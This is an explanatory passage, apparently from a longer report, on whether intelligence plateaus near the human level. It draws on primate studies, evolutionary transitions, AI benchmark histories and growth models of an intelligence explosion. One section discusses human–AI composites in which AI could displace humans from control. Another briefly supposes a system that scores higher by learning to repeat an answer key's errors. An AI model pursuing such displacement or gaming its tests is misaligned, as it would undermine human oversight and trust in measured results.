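Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the two explanations in 2007 by giving the same problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. If humans simply have better brains, the children should have done better on every kind of problem. On problems about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third.

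Critics of such comparisons, including the psychologist David Leavens, object that they confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. The children had grown up in homes full of people and took instructions from a member of their own species, whereas the apes had neither advantage. Children of two and a half also have most of their mental development ahead of them. Adult humans are much better than adult chimpanzees at physical problems too, but they have had decades of culture, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to their brains.

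The experiment still makes it less likely that humans are just better all-round thinkers from the start. The two explanations are compatible, since learning well from others requires a brain capable of it.

### What a somewhat better mind could do

If better brains explain most of the gap between humans and other primates, a modest change in a mind can have huge effects. Primates went from fishing for termites to spaceflight with about three times as many neurons. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, similarly took the history of human evolution as evidence that investment in better brains had not run into sharply diminishing returns.

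On the cultural explanation, a small change can also have a large effect, but for a reason that may not apply twice. Suppose a group invents ten skills in each generation and passes on a fixed share of all the skills it has. Its stock of skills levels off at 20 if it passes on half, at 100 if it passes on 90%, and at 1,000 if it passes on 99%. Learning a little more faithfully makes the group far more capable, even if nobody in it gets better at inventing.

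AI systems have already taken in much of human culture, so a somewhat better AI would start with roughly the knowledge people have and add to it somewhat faster. Vinding goes further in *When Machines Improve Machines*, arguing that whether intelligence can explode is basically a question of whether the economy can. He thinks recent trends in economic growth and hardware give some reason for doubt. But machines that can copy what they learn might pass on nearly 100% of it. In the example, a group that loses no skills never levels off, although it still gains only ten a generation. How fast it advances depends on how long a generation lasts and how inventive its members are.

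The jump from apes to humans might be a poor guide to AI even if brains matter most. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so those abilities could appear quite suddenly once selection began to favour something close to them. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so he expects AI to progress more continuously.

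Culture seems to explain a large part of the gap between humans and apes, which weakens the case for attributing the moon landing to humans having three times as many neurons. It can't explain the whole gap, because people who have read the same books and work in the same laboratories still differ greatly in what they discover. A better mind with the same culture should therefore get further, though we can't tell how much further from the comparison with apes.

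### Are humans near the minimum?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has suggested that humans are close to the bottom of the range of minds that could build a technological civilisation. In an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, called us probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He said that we fill this niche because we got there first, and not because we are ideally suited to it. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

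1. The intelligence of our ancestors rose gradually.
2. A species starts a technological civilisation soon after it becomes intelligent enough.
3. So the first species to start one is only slightly more intelligent than it had to be.

The second step is the doubtful one. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Several isolated populations then took it up independently within a few thousand years of each other. It would be a strange coincidence for all their brains to have crossed the same threshold at nearly the same time. The end of the last ice age, which gave them all a warmer and steadier climate, explains the timing better. People may therefore have been intelligent enough to farm long before they began, and somewhat above the minimum needed. The cultural explanation also predicts a delay, because knowledge takes time to build up.

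Bostrom could reply that 300,000 years is only about a twentieth of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That seems fair, and humans may well be nearer the bottom than the top of the range of minds able to start a civilisation. We could be near both only if that range were extremely narrow, and nobody has given a reason to expect that. The argument does not give an estimate of how far the range extends above us.

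### Transitions in evolution

The biologists Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason to expect living things to become more complex over time. They suggested that some lineages did so through a few major transitions, which changed how organisms store and transmit information. In many of these transitions, things that once reproduced on their own became parts of something larger. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells into animals and plants.

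*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) ends its revised list of transitions with societies with natural language, which gave humans a second system of inheritance beside their genes. Some biologists would remove this entry. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025), they object that language did not turn people into parts of a higher-level individual, and nobody should read the list as a series of milestones toward human intelligence.

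Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) apply the idea to minds in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*. They propose that cognition evolved through five changes in how information flows through a nervous system.

| Type of nervous system | Example | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Fast coordination of a body with many cells |
| Centralised | Flatworm | Decisions that combine several senses |
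| Recurrent | Honeybee | Working memory, and learning about events separated in time |
| Laminated | Crow | Several interacting loops that process the same information in parallel |
| Reflective | Human | Control over the brain's own flow of information, and efficient use of symbolic language |

In their account, each change probably began as a way to do the same things more efficiently. For example, a recurrent network can send a signal through the same neurons several times, which may use less energy than growing extra layers. The animals might have gained no new abilities at first, but their descendants could evolve abilities that had not been possible before. If AI went through a similar change, tests of current performance might not detect it.

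Barron and colleagues also reject the idea of a ladder with humans at the top. They describe a tree instead, and call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". A nematode worm survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a large, flexible brain is of little use to an animal that lives for a few weeks. They allow for further transitions but don't predict one. They note that ordinary computers already have a form of the feature that distinguishes human cognition, since a program can in principle rewrite itself, although few do.

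### Humans as part of a larger individual

The next transition might combine humans with AI. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey first made this case in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), and he and Michael Hochberg developed it in a 2025 opinion piece. They model the transition on the origin of the complex cell, which began when two microbes joined. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a future in which humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would serve as the informational hub.

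Natural selection can act on a combination of humans and AI only if the combination reproduces. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers two ways this might happen. Society could give every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Pairs of humans and AI systems would then vary and pass on their traits together, and some would leave more descendants than others. Businesses might also reproduce if they stored their routines and decision rules in AI systems that could be copied to start new firms. Market competition would favour the combinations that copied themselves best, and firms would keep the employees who fitted in.

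Rainey warns that the species that starts such a transition need not end up in charge. Of the two microbes that formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Hochberg is less worried, and calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in many earlier transitions.

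This form of displacement would require AI to be better placed than people to coordinate the whole, but not more intelligent than them. It would be slow if it relied on human children, who take decades to have children of their own, but firms could multiply much faster. The result wouldn't have to be a superhuman mind. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI composite could be an individual in evolutionary terms but still need further organisation to think as one.

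### A postbiological universe

Some astronomers and philosophers think that biological intelligence is usually brief. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, argued in 2003 that civilisations will improve their intelligence whenever they can, and that those much older than ours have therefore probably become machines. The astronomer Martin Rees expects organic intelligence to be a short stage before a much longer era of machines. The philosopher Susan Schneider says a civilisation may need only a few hundred years to get from radio to artificial minds.

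The argument depends on the machine phase of a civilisation lasting far longer than the biological phase. If a civilisation stays biological for 300 years after inventing radio and then consists of machines for a billion years, someone who came across it at a random moment after that invention would be more than three million times as likely to find machines as living creatures. But this assumes that machines replace their makers and then last for a billion years. Since nobody has observed another civilisation, the calculation cannot support either assumption.

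Our failure to find aliens is weak evidence against the view that human-level intelligence is a transitional stage. A spacefaring species could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of the galaxy's age. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* points out that an AI that replaced its makers would probably spread through space itself, so the rise of AI can't explain why we haven't found any. If long-lived machine civilisations were common and tended to expand, we might expect to see one. However, Mills and colleagues caution that people have searched only a tiny part of the sky.

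Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, fits the same idea into a six-epoch history of the universe, which runs from physics and chemistry to intelligence that fills the cosmos. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023) judges his dates obsolete, partly because scientists are so far from understanding the brain. That objection hardly applies to AI that developers train without copying a brain. A bigger problem is that Kurzweil treats history as a single upward path, a picture of evolution that Barron and colleagues reject.

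### Learning from one case

As far as we know, human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where intelligence like ours evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced it, so we can't straightforwardly infer from our own existence which case is ours.

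Abilities that evolved in other lineages are better evidence than our own of how easily intelligence evolves, because we would be here whether or not those abilities had appeared. Octopuses use tools and solve problems, although their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm. This suggests that a good deal of intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, but it doesn't show whether the last step to human abilities was also easy.

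The timing of our arrival is harder to interpret. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared much earlier, so it probably takes far longer than a star lasts and we were lucky. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative, though they don't claim to have refuted Carter. They suggest that intelligent life couldn't evolve until the Earth had become habitable for complex life, for instance by building up enough oxygen.

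They also explain why an event that isn't improbable might happen only once. The first species to fill a niche can keep others out of it, and humans may have done this to other hominins. For the same reason, the absence of a more intelligent species on Earth is poor evidence of a ceiling on intelligence. If such a species could evolve after us, we have left it little room, and the 12,000 years since the first farms is very little time for it to evolve.

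## How long AI has stayed near the human level on measured tasks

Machines offer a more direct test of whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. If it does, AI systems should improve more slowly or stop improving as they approach the best human performance. For a few tasks, records of machine performance run from about novice level to world-champion level or beyond.

### Four crossings of the human range

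AI Impacts (2020), a research project that collects evidence on how AI develops, estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks. In the video game StarCraft, machines took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. Four other cases have enough detail to check.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A rating of 800 (1957) | A rating above any human's (2006) | About 49 |
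| Go | Better than human beginners (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | More than 30 |
| Draughts | Able to beat novices (about 1956 to 1961) | Level with the world champion (1994) | 33 to 38 |
| Image recognition | 81% correct, the median of five volunteers (2012) | 94.9% correct, the better of two trained people (2015) | 3 |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which uses Elo ratings. These predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player with a lead of $d$ points should get this share of the available points:

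$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as many game points. Beginners are rated about 800, and the highest human rating as of 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore says programs passed the best humans in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts this a year earlier, with a different program. The date when programs reached beginner level is less certain, because it comes from a graph whose author gave no source.

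Chess programs kept improving just as fast after they passed the best humans. Their top Elo rating rose from 800 to 2902 in the 49 years to 2006, a gain of 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year. Machine ratings come largely from games between machines, so they may not be exactly comparable with human ones, but if they are, Carlsen at his best would score about two points in a hundred games against the 2020 program. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same history could count as linear or exponential progress, but the curve doesn't bend at the human level on either scale.

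The period when AI played Go within the human range is harder to date. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which rarely played in tournaments. She dates the end of the period indirectly, using results from 2017. In May, DeepMind's AlphaGo won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win at least 11% of its games against Ke Jie, as its three wins suggest, the newer version should at least match him.

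Most of the 30 years passed before Go programs could challenge a professional. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that in 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old child only with an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. So progress sped up near the top of the human range. Professional play is not inherently easier to improve on than amateur play, and the likely reason for the speedup is that DeepMind had just combined deep neural networks with search.

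In draughts, machines stopped near the human level because the game left little room above it. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games in 1994 with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. It never beat him. In 2007 computer scientists proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A draw is therefore the best result that anyone can force, and Tinsley could already get one against a strong machine. Chess evidently has a lot more room above the human level.

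The image recognition figures cover a much narrower range of human performance. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a system gets five guesses at what each picture shows. The volunteers in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) were the researchers and a few friends, who got between 74% and 89% right. If the researchers had used their best volunteer as the beginner, the 2012 system, which got about 85%, would not have reached beginner level, and the crossing would have been even shorter. The upper mark is also low, because hardly anyone practises labelling photographs. A high score on ImageNet didn't make machines as good as people at recognising things in general. Years later, MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reported that people still did better in real-world uses.

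### Is the human range tiny?

Several of these crossings took decades, which is surprising if people are all about equally intelligent compared with other possible minds. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny "in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius. Slate Star Codex suggested that an AI could therefore, for example, reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

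In reply, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* denies that similar designs imply similar performance. Breaking one part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't make the machine easy to build, and adding a random part won't improve it. Everyone carries some harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability even if brains were extremely hard to improve. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* also rejects the inference that humans must fall within a narrow range of ability because their brains are nearly identical. The differences in performance are large. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

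Board games may exaggerate the range of human ability, though. Slate Star Codex compares a chess player to a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only *Minecraft*. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it is absurdly slow. Brains that evolved for other purposes might play chess in a similarly roundabout way, so that weak players barely improve on random moves while strong ones have found a way to use more of the brain. The post gives driving as a counterexample. It relies on seeing and moving, which brains are good at, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

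The sample also leans towards slow crossings. One of the post's readers commented that people hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance. Electronic computers beat the best human at arithmetic almost as soon as they existed, so there was no reason to follow a contest for decades. Missing data is a related problem. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that developers sometimes test programs only against experts, so nobody knows when the machine passed a beginner at those tasks.

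The time AI takes to cross the human range on a task depends on the computing power and money available, so even a reliable figure from the past may not apply now. People with modest budgets improved chess programs using the chips of their day. If effective compute is now growing tenfold a year, the same improvement could take much less time. AI Impacts adds that past crossings would be a poor guide if progress started to come from recursive self-improvement.

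Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparently dull to apparently brilliant. He also noted that this took less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years. That seems a fair summary for general systems, which took much longer than a day but much less time than chess programs did. His claim that there is a lot of room above Einstein is separate. The decades that machines spent in the human range don't count against it, and the evidence from chess supports it, at least for chess.

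### When people stopped helping chess computers

Slate Star Codex mentions that after Deep Blue's victory, humans remained better at parts of chess, and that teams of a human and a computer could beat either alone.

Kasparov tried this in 1998, in a match in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The computers handled tactical calculation for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

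An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and machines. Teams of people with computers did better than the strongest computers alone. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at choosing which positions their programs should analyze more deeply and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than being good at chess.

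It is harder to say when people stopped adding anything to the programs' play. The main federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, lets them consult programs. By the early 2020s, almost every game in its world championship finals ended in a draw. This suggests that human judgement no longer added much, since otherwise the players with the best judgement should have won more often. The draws could also mean that programs had become so strong that neither side ever made a losing mistake. Either way, people still contributed for at least eight years after Deep Blue, and their contribution had probably almost disappeared within twenty-five.

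People's contribution in chess lasted because they and the programs made different mistakes, and it faded as the programs made fewer mistakes. The same might happen in other kinds of work, though chess is unusually favourable to machines because everything relevant to a game is on the board. A doctor, by contrast, may know things about a patient that nobody has written down.

Human players have also learned from machines. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argue that AI has improved human play. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is higher than it would have been without machines to learn from. So the best human level has risen, but far less than the machines' level.

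### General systems since 2023

A chess program is no use for anything else, so its progress might not resemble that of more general systems. Four series of measurements cover these:

- **ARC-AGI-3** is a set of interactive puzzle environments from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The system has to work out the rules for itself.
- **FrontierMath Tier 4** is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute.
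- **The Epoch Capabilities Index** combines results from many different tests on a single scale.
- **METR's time horizon** is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, here 50%. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its tasks mostly involve software.

| Series | Human reference point | Earlier results | Later results |
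|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every environment | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026), 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematicians wrote the problems, but there is no standard human score | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | 125.8 (March 2023), 142.3 (December 2024) | 150 (August 2025), 167 (September 2026) |
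| METR's 50% time horizon | How long skilled people take over each task | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023), 214 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026), at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |

The most recent scores in the first three rows are from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, AI scores rose from almost zero to well over 50% in about six months. That rise looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture than AI's progress in chess does.

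*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also reports a score of 99.9% from the same day. Both scores are for the same model, but they come from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for all companies' models. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to help the model keep track of what it has seen. It isn't obvious which score to compare with a person's, since people are allowed to remember things in whatever way comes naturally.

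As with Elo, whether progress on these puzzles seems to speed up depends on the scale. The best score rose by about 30 points in the four months to July, from 0.5% to 30.2%, and by another 32 in the following six weeks, to 62.7%. Expressed as odds, these scores are about 1 to 200, a little under 1 to 2, and about 5 to 3, so the odds roughly tripled every month in both periods.

The two FrontierMath scores, 5% and 97.6%, come from different versions of the test. The first was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch released the corrected set in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise may therefore come from better questions, though corrections alone could hardly explain a rise that large. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), from a Chinese technology news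 outlet, gives both scores and reports that Epoch now considers the test saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best systems apart.

AI can also go quickly from getting almost every question on a test wrong to getting almost every one right because the questions are similarly hard. If every bar in a high-jump competition were between 1.99 and 2.01 metres, an athlete who improved by a few centimetres could go from clearing none to clearing all of them. Tier 4 was meant to contain only very hard problems, so scores on it are little evidence of how long AI took to get from the level of a weak mathematics student to that of a professor.

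The index avoids this problem by combining easy and hard tests, an approach that Genewein and colleagues consider a sound basis for extrapolating capabilities. The index rose by about 9 points a year from March 2023 to December 2024, and by about 16 a year from August 2025 to September 2026. These systems had already passed people on many of the tests, so a barrier near the human level should have slowed the rise by now, but it hasn't.

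The time horizons also rose fast, but the latest ones are very uncertain. METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. It later corrected its method and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, is only a lower bound. There is no published horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

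### What the scores can't show

Tests with a maximum score can't distinguish a system slightly better than people from one that is far better. People can solve everything in ARC-AGI-3, so a system with full marks could be at the human level or anywhere above it. A series of such tests can show that AI has reached the human level, but not how long it stays there.

Time horizons have no maximum, but they too have a less dramatic interpretation. Ord compares them to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure the reliability of machines. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. It completes 95% of one-hour tasks, and its 50% horizon is about 13.5 hours. If the risk falls to 0.5% an hour, the horizon rises to 138 hours, more than three working weeks, but success on one-hour tasks rises only to 99.5%. As the risk approaches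 zero, the horizon approaches infinity.

Ord thinks that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, however long they are. The system might still learn poorly on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another system might do the same work with much less computing power, or solve harder problems of the same kind. METR's tasks also stop at about 16 hours of human work, while many of the projects that matter most to people take months.

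Ranking intelligences on a single line from mouse to Einstein may be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that talk of intelligence growing exponentially presupposes that intelligences can be put in order. Slate Star Codex suggested that machines may only seem to stay at the human level because their very uneven strengths and weaknesses average out there. A time horizon is this kind of average, so two systems with the same horizon could fail at quite different tasks.

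### Who can mark the answers?

Measuring AI above the human level requires someone to judge work that no person could have done. Tests usually compare answers with a key, but people write the keys. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that gets every question right scores 95%, and one that has learned to repeat the key's errors can score higher. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, needed extensive corrections even though specialists wrote it.

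Some fields don't need an answer key. In chess, two programs can play each other, and the rules decide who won even if no human understands why. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI in a single batch, many with Lean proofs. People can be very confident in such proofs before anyone understands them, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does and decide whether the theorem is worth having.

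Events can settle some other questions. If a system predicts which of two bridge designs will crack first, engineers can build both and wait. But this could take thirty years, and for a new constitution or a theory of history there may be no agreed result to wait for. Judges then have to rely on their own opinion, and they may reward an answer because it is persuasive or mark down a good one because they can't follow it.

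### Learning from people and learning from results

The same difficulty affects training. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and a model that did this perfectly would write what a person would write, mistakes included. Language models might therefore stall near the human level for a reason that didn't apply to Rybka, which found its moves mainly by calculation. There is also far more ordinary writing to learn from than writing by the best person in each field, so imitation might get a system to a mediocre level quickly and then improve it slowly.

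Imitation can still produce a system better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on chess games between players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than any one player's choice. But the same method gave no such gain when the training games included players rated up to 1500. Like a vote, it removes mistakes that people don't share, but it can't supply an idea that none of them had.

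In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind compared the two ways of learning directly. They trained one neural network to predict the moves of human experts. They gave another network of the same design only the rules and let it play against itself. Within 24 hours of training, the self-taught network was the stronger player, although it was worse at predicting experts' moves.

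The second network belonged to AlphaGo Zero, and its successor AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. It works as a loop:

1. The network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
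4. The network learns to suggest the moves that the search preferred and to predict the results of the games.
5. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

No step requires a human example or a human judge. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games never become too easy to learn from.

AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training. DeepMind estimated its rating at just under 3500. In a single training run it crossed the human range without levelling off there, which had taken earlier chess programs 49 years. It needed thousands of specialised chips, and decades of research had gone into the method. Whether AI crosses the human range in hours or decades depends partly on whether we count the time spent on training or on research.

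Developers now use results to train language models too. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries many solutions to a problem, a program checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. Genewein and colleagues think that data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world may overcome a shortage of good human text. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The first widely used models with a lot of training on verifiable rewards appeared later that year. This timing is consistent with the training helping, but developers changed many other things at about the same time, so it may not be the cause.

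Ord warns that performance may level off in fields without an automatic way to check answers, even with unlimited computing power. The index could miss this because most of its tests have answers that a program can mark. Such tests are chosen because they are cheap to run, but they cover the very tasks on which training by results works best. A system that had stalled at the human level in political judgement could go on setting records in mathematics and programming, and its overall score would keep rising.

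## Mathematical models of how fast the passage could be

AI progress has not slowed near the human level so far, but people have done most of the work of improving AI. Good's argument is about what happens when machines do that work. Economists already have an equation that relates research effort to technical progress, and several recent papers replace the researchers in it with AI. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The modified equation turns this thesis into a comparison between two numbers that people can try to measure.

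### The standard model

The equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it improves, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is how productive each of them is. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress.

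The exponent $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a percentage growth rate of $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology advances. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too.

Now suppose that AI systems can do all the research as well as people, and let $A$ be their efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power $C$ multiplied by $A$. As Ord shows, putting $L = CA$ into the equation gives

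$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

A rise in efficiency adds researchers, which raises the exponent by $\lambda$, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the exponent by $\beta$. Computing power stays fixed in this version because software can improve in weeks, while chip factories take years to build.

The outcome depends on whether the exponent is above or below 1. The table shows how much $A$ grows if it starts at 1 and $\delta C^{\lambda}$ equals 1.

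| Exponent | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.1-fold | 12.9-fold | 3,125-fold |
| 1.0 | 2.7-fold | 7.4-fold | 55-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.5-fold | 5.4-fold | 19-fold |

In all three cases $A$ begins by growing at a rate of 100% a year. With an exponent of 1 the rate never changes, so growth is exponential. With 0.8 it falls to 56% by the end of the fourth year. With 1.2 it rises to 500%, and the solution to the equation is

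$$A(t) = \frac{1}{(1 - 0.2t)^5}$$

which becomes infinite after five years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a narrower meaning than Vinge's. It is an extreme form of super-exponential growth, which is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, so that its percentage rate has no ceiling.

Nobody expects anything to become infinite, but Ord thinks such a model can be useful if it fits for a while, just as exponential growth describes a young population well until food runs short. In practice, the three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, the most explosive one is less than a quarter ahead of the one that is slowing down, and measurements of AI progress are rarely precise enough to detect that difference.

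The model also describes efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord suggests calling the result a "labour explosion", since it produces ever more AI workers of the same ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to make their successors more intelligent.

### When ideas get harder to find

The exponent is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Each time $A$ doubles, further improvements get harder, and the workforce has to grow by a factor of $2^{\beta/\lambda}$ to maintain the same percentage growth. If AI does the research, doubling $A$ also doubles the workforce. Progress therefore accelerates if doubling efficiency requires less than twice as many researchers, and slows down if it requires more.

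Ideas have become harder to find in many industries. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that steady progress in traditional industries requires ever more research.

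Even so, the chip figures are encouraging for an intelligence explosion. Density doubled roughly 20 times over the same period, so each doubling required only about 16% more researchers. If denser chips had supplied the researchers, each doubling would have provided 100% more, and progress would have accelerated. The figures for the American economy as a whole are much less promising, since Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had to grow far faster than productivity. Whether falling research productivity would prevent an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how fast it falls.

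For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which they call the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The efficiency of software has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of staff at leading laboratories and the computing power available for experiments. So the return is

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

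which is exactly on the border between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of annual software improvement, ranging from 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Assuming the same growth in research effort, the return would be about 0.8 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Headcount is also a crude measure of research effort because it includes sales and payroll staff.

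*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that if AI did all the research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. A follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also models how close software is to its limits. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates of research returns, so their agreement on this point is not independent support.

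### Software, chips and money

Besides improving its own software, AI could speed up its progress by helping to design better chips or manufacture more of them. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, roughly estimates the chance that each of these feedback loops would be enough by itself to sustain acceleration once AI has automated the research. Its estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

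These are judgements, not measurements, but their order makes sense. A chip factory can help pay for another factory without anyone having a new idea. But factories take the longest to build, so the loop most likely to keep accelerating is probably the slowest to start.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine feedback between different kinds of research with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, which assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The six years therefore begin only once AI can do all software research without people, which it can't yet do, and the result depends on automation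 continuing to spread.

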